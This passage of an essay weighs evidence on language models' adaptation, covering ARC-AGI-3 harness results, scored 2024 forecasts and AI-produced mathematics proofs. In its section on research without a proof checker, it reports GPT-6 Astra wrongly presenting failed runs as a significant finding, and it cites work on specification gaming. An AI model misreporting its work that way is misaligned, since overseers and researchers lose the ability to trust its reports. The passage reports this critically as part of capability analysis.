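The two columns of the table differ in the harness, the software that passes text and moves between the model and the game. The standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes in its replies. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to a direct test of Claim B. The original harness deleted the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The weights were the same and Sol wrote a sixth as many tokens, so neither training nor extra computation explains the gain. Sol had learned things about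 each game that helped it later, and the original harness had discarded the text that contained them.

OpenAI changed two settings at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Some of the gain may also have come from matching the conditions of Sol's training, where the reasoning stays in its context. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that keeping the history matters a lot by itself. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% in the provider's.

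Chollet accepted such settings as fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objected only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, not to general features available to every customer. The comparison in the article's headline is less fair because OpenAI's 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier than the secret ones on which Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

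Purpose-built harnesses can greatly change the results. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another, it scored 0% both with and without it. *ARC-AGI-3* reasonably concludes that the model could read the grids well enough to win, and that the harness supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a more general strategy. Their harness has the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against everything it has seen, and use it to plan. The model scored about 99% on the public games without any change to its weights. But they reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model and kept the better result, so they selected attempts partly by the benchmark's own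 score. ARC Prize attaches little importance to public scores anyway, because a program that replays recorded human moves gets 100%.

Astra built similar tools itself. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a program to navigate a maze-like game, then others to handle combat, predict the movements of guards, and check its predictions against what happened. When it couldn't run code, it invented a shorthand for its notes. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which referred to mechanisms it had discovered in that game.

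Frieder writes that in the ARC-AGI-3 version of that system, learning during the test "happens only through the context and the agent's own files". The system does not train any weights on the test games. The agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that remain when the context fills up. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

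These results clearly show adaptation, because the prompt doesn't include a game's controls or goal and the player has to discover them. They are also better evidence of rule acquisition than the puzzle scores. ARC Prize rejected games that were too similar to existing ones, using a rough test of whether one short program could solve both. But companies could train their models on millions of invented games, as they may have done with puzzles, and the individual mechanisms (doors, guards, things that extend or rotate) are surely familiar to the models. Chollet always accepted that new programs consist of old parts. In 2024 he said that language models could not put those parts together for a new case, but frozen models did so in game after game.

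ARC Prize does not regard Astra as a general intelligence, and said at launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It defines its benchmarks as measures of the remaining gap between machines and people, so it designs each new version to be hard for machines that do well on the last. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require players to create new ideas. Replacing a solved test is reasonable, but low scores on the newest version can't then be used to defend a claim that the older versions were meant to test.

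### How the forecasts turned out

In an interview with Patel in June 2024, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. Six months later, o3-preview scored 87.5%. Chollet had also said that it would matter how a model reached that score, which remains an open question for o3-preview because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. o3 is a language model in the sense he meant, even though ARC Prize now puts reasoning models in a separate category. It is a network that predicts text, and his doubt concerned what such networks would achieve.

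Greenblatt gave probabilities the same month, and so did eggsyntax in *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt: three engineers with $10 million and a year could get GPT-4o past typical people, for under $100 per puzzle | 70% | Never tested |
| The same team could reach 85% | 35% | Never tested |
| Greenblatt: his method would beat typical people with a next-generation model that sees much better | 60% | Not tested as stated |
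| The same method would reach 85% | 30% | Not tested as stated |
| Greenblatt: next-generation models will substantially raise ARC scores | 80% | Happened |
| eggsyntax: language models keep improving on ARC and Blocksworld with scale | 75% | Happened, if training to reason counts as scale |
| eggsyntax: language models alone reach 85% before hybrids with tools | 10% | Happened |
| eggsyntax: the next generation with Python reaches 85% | 60% | Overtaken by o3 |
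| eggsyntax: the generation after that with Python reaches 85% | 75% | Almost certainly true |

Greenblatt's first four forecasts have conditions too specific for anyone to score them strictly. The first looks good: Greenblatt guessed that typical people would solve about 70% of the public puzzles, and o3-preview solved 82.8% with six samples. But OpenAI did not disclose which model it started from or what the project cost. The evidence for the last row of the table is indirect, since Frieder's open-weight model passed 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 by writing and testing programs. eggsyntax also gave a 65% chance that the current approach would eventually produce original AI research, but called that forecast too vague to test.

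The 10% forecast is the most informative failure. In June 2024 it was natural to expect that language models would need a code interpreter to do well on ARC, but o3-preview reached 87.5% when the best hybrid had scored 53.6%. One could object that the high-scoring run broke the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, or that o3 would count as a hybrid if it performs the search Chollet hypothesized. Even so, eggsyntax noted in a later review that Gemini 3 Deep Think had also passed 85% on the original puzzles, with little notice.

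ARC Prize's forecasts had mixed success. In December 2024 it expected that ARC-AGI-2 might hold o3 below 30% even with heavy computation, and the released version of o3 scored 1–2%. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, it expected that models would still need far more actions than people even when they solved a game. Astra disproved this within six months of the launch. ARC Prize now says that a model either fails to understand a game or, once it has worked out the rules, plays about as efficiently as a person.

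## New mathematical results from models and proof checkers

Unlike an ARC puzzle, an open problem in mathematics has no known answer. A model that solves one can't have retrieved the finished solution from its training data, though it may have retrieved the methods.

A proof checker such as Lean can also check the result, and it almost never accepts a wrong proof. The main remaining risk is that someone mistranslated the problem into formal language. Because the check is so reliable, large-scale sampling should help more in mathematics than in almost any other field. Claim A, that sampling and selection account for the results, is therefore most likely to be true in this field.

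### FunSearch

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind applied a system called FunSearch to the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points with $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each $n$. With two coordinates, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and no fifth point can be added. For example, (2,2) is ruled out because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3).

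With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points. *X-evolve* (2025), a later study of the same problem, puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about $10^{779}$. FunSearch searched these sets indirectly, using its language model to write only a short function that assigns each point a "priority". As *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) explains, fixed code then starts with an empty set, adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden triple. The size of the finished set is the function's score.

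FunSearch kept a database of functions that ran quickly and without errors. It showed the model some of the best and prompted it to write a new one. DeepMind's researchers put the number of programs at about a million per problem. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496.

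Selection can achieve more in this kind of loop than with independent samples, because each round starts from earlier winners. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and one correct setting. Someone guessing blindly has about a million combinations to try. But if a display shows how many switches are right, they can open the lock by trying each switch once and keeping the flips that raise the count. The earlier limit, that choosing among $N$ samples makes an answer at most $N$ times as likely, doesn't apply here. Random changes might therefore work as well as a language model's suggestions, and we can find out only by experiment.

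FunSearch's developers compared it with other methods on admissible sets, which are used to build large cap sets in higher dimensions. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) reports that they couldn't find the same sets with random mutations, a SAT solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints) or a different language model. So scoring the suggestions was not enough on its own, and the choice of model mattered. The model they used, Codey, had apparently not been trained on anything specific to cap sets or combinatorics.

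People also contributed a good deal by writing the fixed code and reading the programs that FunSearch produced. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how they noticed symmetries in these programs and restricted the search to sets with the same symmetries. The narrower search led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the lower bound for cap sets. Repeating the experiment now would prove less, because newer models may have trained on the record-breaking program.

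### AlphaEvolve and weaker models

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, needs thousands of programs, whereas FunSearch needed about a million. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the same basic loop, in which a model alters the better programs in a population and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results. Writing a good evaluator can be hard, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

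One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to pack 26 circles into a square of side 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. It reached 2.63586. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares this and other scores with those of a similar open-source system, run with either Google's Gemini 2.5 or Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model.

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve, Qwen | CodeEvolve, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
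| 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
| 32 circles in a square | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle | higher | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |
| 12 hexagons in a hexagon | lower | 3.94191 | 4.01092 | 4.00001 |

The smaller model was good enough for circles in a square but fell behind on the other three problems. With 26 circles, a simplified search procedure needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one. So on problems with a smooth numerical score, a decent search can make up for part of a model's weakness, and Claim A is at least half right.

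Results also depend on what the model reads. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested a similar system with and without a step that looks up relevant research. In predicting the properties of molecules, the system without this step raised its score from 0.791 to 0.797 in the first generation and then stopped improving. With the step, it reached 0.815. The literature contained ideas the system lacked, and the system could use them once they were in its context.

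### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An internal system found the proof in September 2026.

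OpenAI's staff launched groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their group. The staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem by showing that the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction, can break down without any outside force.

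The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and added the Euler solution to the agents' prompts. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The successful group, whose prompt included the Euler solution, ran about 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first launch. The work on this problem used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars".

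The agents built on one another's partial results rather than producing 10,000 finished proofs for Lean to filter, and the staff, with Codex, chose which results to spread. This selection must have helped, since the staff abandoned most of the other problems and steered the group that succeeded. But OpenAI did not report a run with fewer agents or without the shared ideas, so nobody can say how much it helped.

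The weights were not fixed either, because OpenAI was still training the model and moved the agents to a newer version when one became available. The run is therefore a poor test of Claim B, that a frozen model cannot learn while in use. However, the agents' use of the Euler solution does count against the claim. The solution was new, so the agents that used it presumably took it from their context, unless the newer version had trained on it, a possibility OpenAI does not discuss.

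The mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had the central idea earlier, according to Scientific American. They realised that the outside force, which most experts ignored, might be a way to make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach with Anthropic's models, and by 15 August they had proved that the Euler equations with a force can break down. OpenAI began after hearing a rumour of their work, and the credit is in dispute. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. So even when a problem is open, we can't completely rule out that something close to the answer reached the training data.

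### One agent and one prompt

A month later OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company said that almost all of the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

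The model received about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Choosing which results to publish makes the release look more impressive than the success rate, but it does not help solve any problem. A model that attempted each of 4,000 problems once, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success each time, would be expected to solve four.

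These results are therefore hard to explain by selection among many complete attempts. The agent may still have tried and dropped many ideas for each proof. Outsiders can't count them because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten of the results. One of the most striking results, about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure and probably took much more computation.

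About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the relevant zeros lie on a particular line. Mathematicians had already shown that at least 41.6% of them do. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised this figure to 67.2% in August 2026.

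Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two copies developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to them, and 30 looked for new ideas without success. Another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Two mathematicians at Anthropic then studied and confirmed the result.

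The second session succeeded with far fewer but much deeper attempts than the first, although it answered an easier question than the one Sumner had asked. If the 60 copies had worked independently, choosing the best of them could have made the result at most 60 times as likely as with one copy. But they also shared ideas and ran thousands of numerical checks, so the factor of 60 doesn't account for much of the selection. The two sessions used 31 million tokens, about 1/4,000 of the number OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes.

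The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself came on 20 November from Alpöge, working with internal Claude models. Harrison Dupré reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge released it as Lean code without a written paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

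Alpöge's role was much larger than Sumner's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is unclear how many approaches failed first, how Alpöge and Claude chose among them, or whether the weights changed during the work. The proof is strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together. It is weaker evidence about frozen models than the less famous August result, which is much better documented.

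### The invariant subspace problem

A rotation of ordinary space about an axis moves most lines but maps the axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles like those of ordinary space, but it can have infinitely many dimensions. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper with an operator that has no such subspace. *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, reports that the paper is five pages long.

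Anthropic credits the work to an internal Claude model, and its researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof from scratch, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had long known of counterexamples in the more general Banach spaces, so an error in the definition could have made a known result look like a breakthrough.

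An audit can't reveal how many failed attempts came before a proof. For this result, it is unclear how many there were or whether the weights changed. The problem rules out the simplest kind of search, though. A program can score a cap set by counting its points, but no comparable test shows that an operator leaves none of infinitely many subspaces unchanged, so each candidate needs its own proof.

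### New combinations of known methods

None of these models can have retrieved a finished solution, so the simplest version of Chollet's retrieval account fails. A more careful version, in which a model can retrieve methods and combine them, fits the mathematicians' descriptions well. Claude's August result combined recent work by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. Anthropic describes the new step as the "courage" to treat the zeros on and off the line in one calculation.

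Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes a similar account from the mathematician Roman Sauer. Sauer's favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. The trick and two papers that rely on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer said "could not be farther apart". He nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, although nobody had had time to read the collection.

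Much of mathematicians' work consists of applying known tricks to problems where no one had thought of using them. According to Chollet's 2024 theory, language models could not do this without outside help. For the results that came from one agent and one prompt, the only outside help was the question and whatever tools the agent had. The company's training probably did teach the model to search for such combinations, but a defender of Chollet's view who makes this point concedes that a language model can now apply known tricks in this way.

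### Are the results mostly counterexamples?

If these successes came mainly from guessing and checking on a huge scale, one might expect unusually many of them to be counterexamples. Refuting a general claim takes only one example, while proving it requires covering every case.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, which gave AI companies no say in the list. In the six months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best year saw four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. OpenAI's October release has nearly the same share, 78 of 372.

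This counts against the idea that the models are good only at finding unusual objects. It is weaker evidence about selection in general, because a proof checker lets a system search through proofs as well as objects, and a counterexample such as Claude's operator may need a difficult proof. But the figures do show that the method is not limited to problems like cap sets, where a program can score every guess.

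### Research without a proof checker

The same companies' models look much less original in ordinary research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. Epoch AI is a research group that studies AI progress. None of the models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

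*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A proof checker would reject an equally bad step in a proof at once, but nothing in the experiment stopped Astra from continuing.

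Stronger models explain part of the contrast with mathematics, since the Navier–Stokes proof and the October results came from more capable systems that OpenAI had not released. The lack of an exact check probably explains more. Models can propose research directions that look promising, but without a check they have to evaluate those ideas themselves, and language models have often been poor at evaluating their own answers.

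Models can still settle for early ideas even when they have a reliable score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a task in which models had to shorten the training of an image classifier and could measure every change. Two of them improved by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. Both considered starting with smaller images, the idea behind Claude Fable's record on the task, but neither tried it.

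In the best-documented mathematical successes, people supplied some of this persistence. OpenAI's staff told different groups of agents to explore different approaches, and Sumner sent Claude back to work after 650 failures. Drawing many samples can help in the same way, because it makes a system try ideas that the model would otherwise mention but not pursue.
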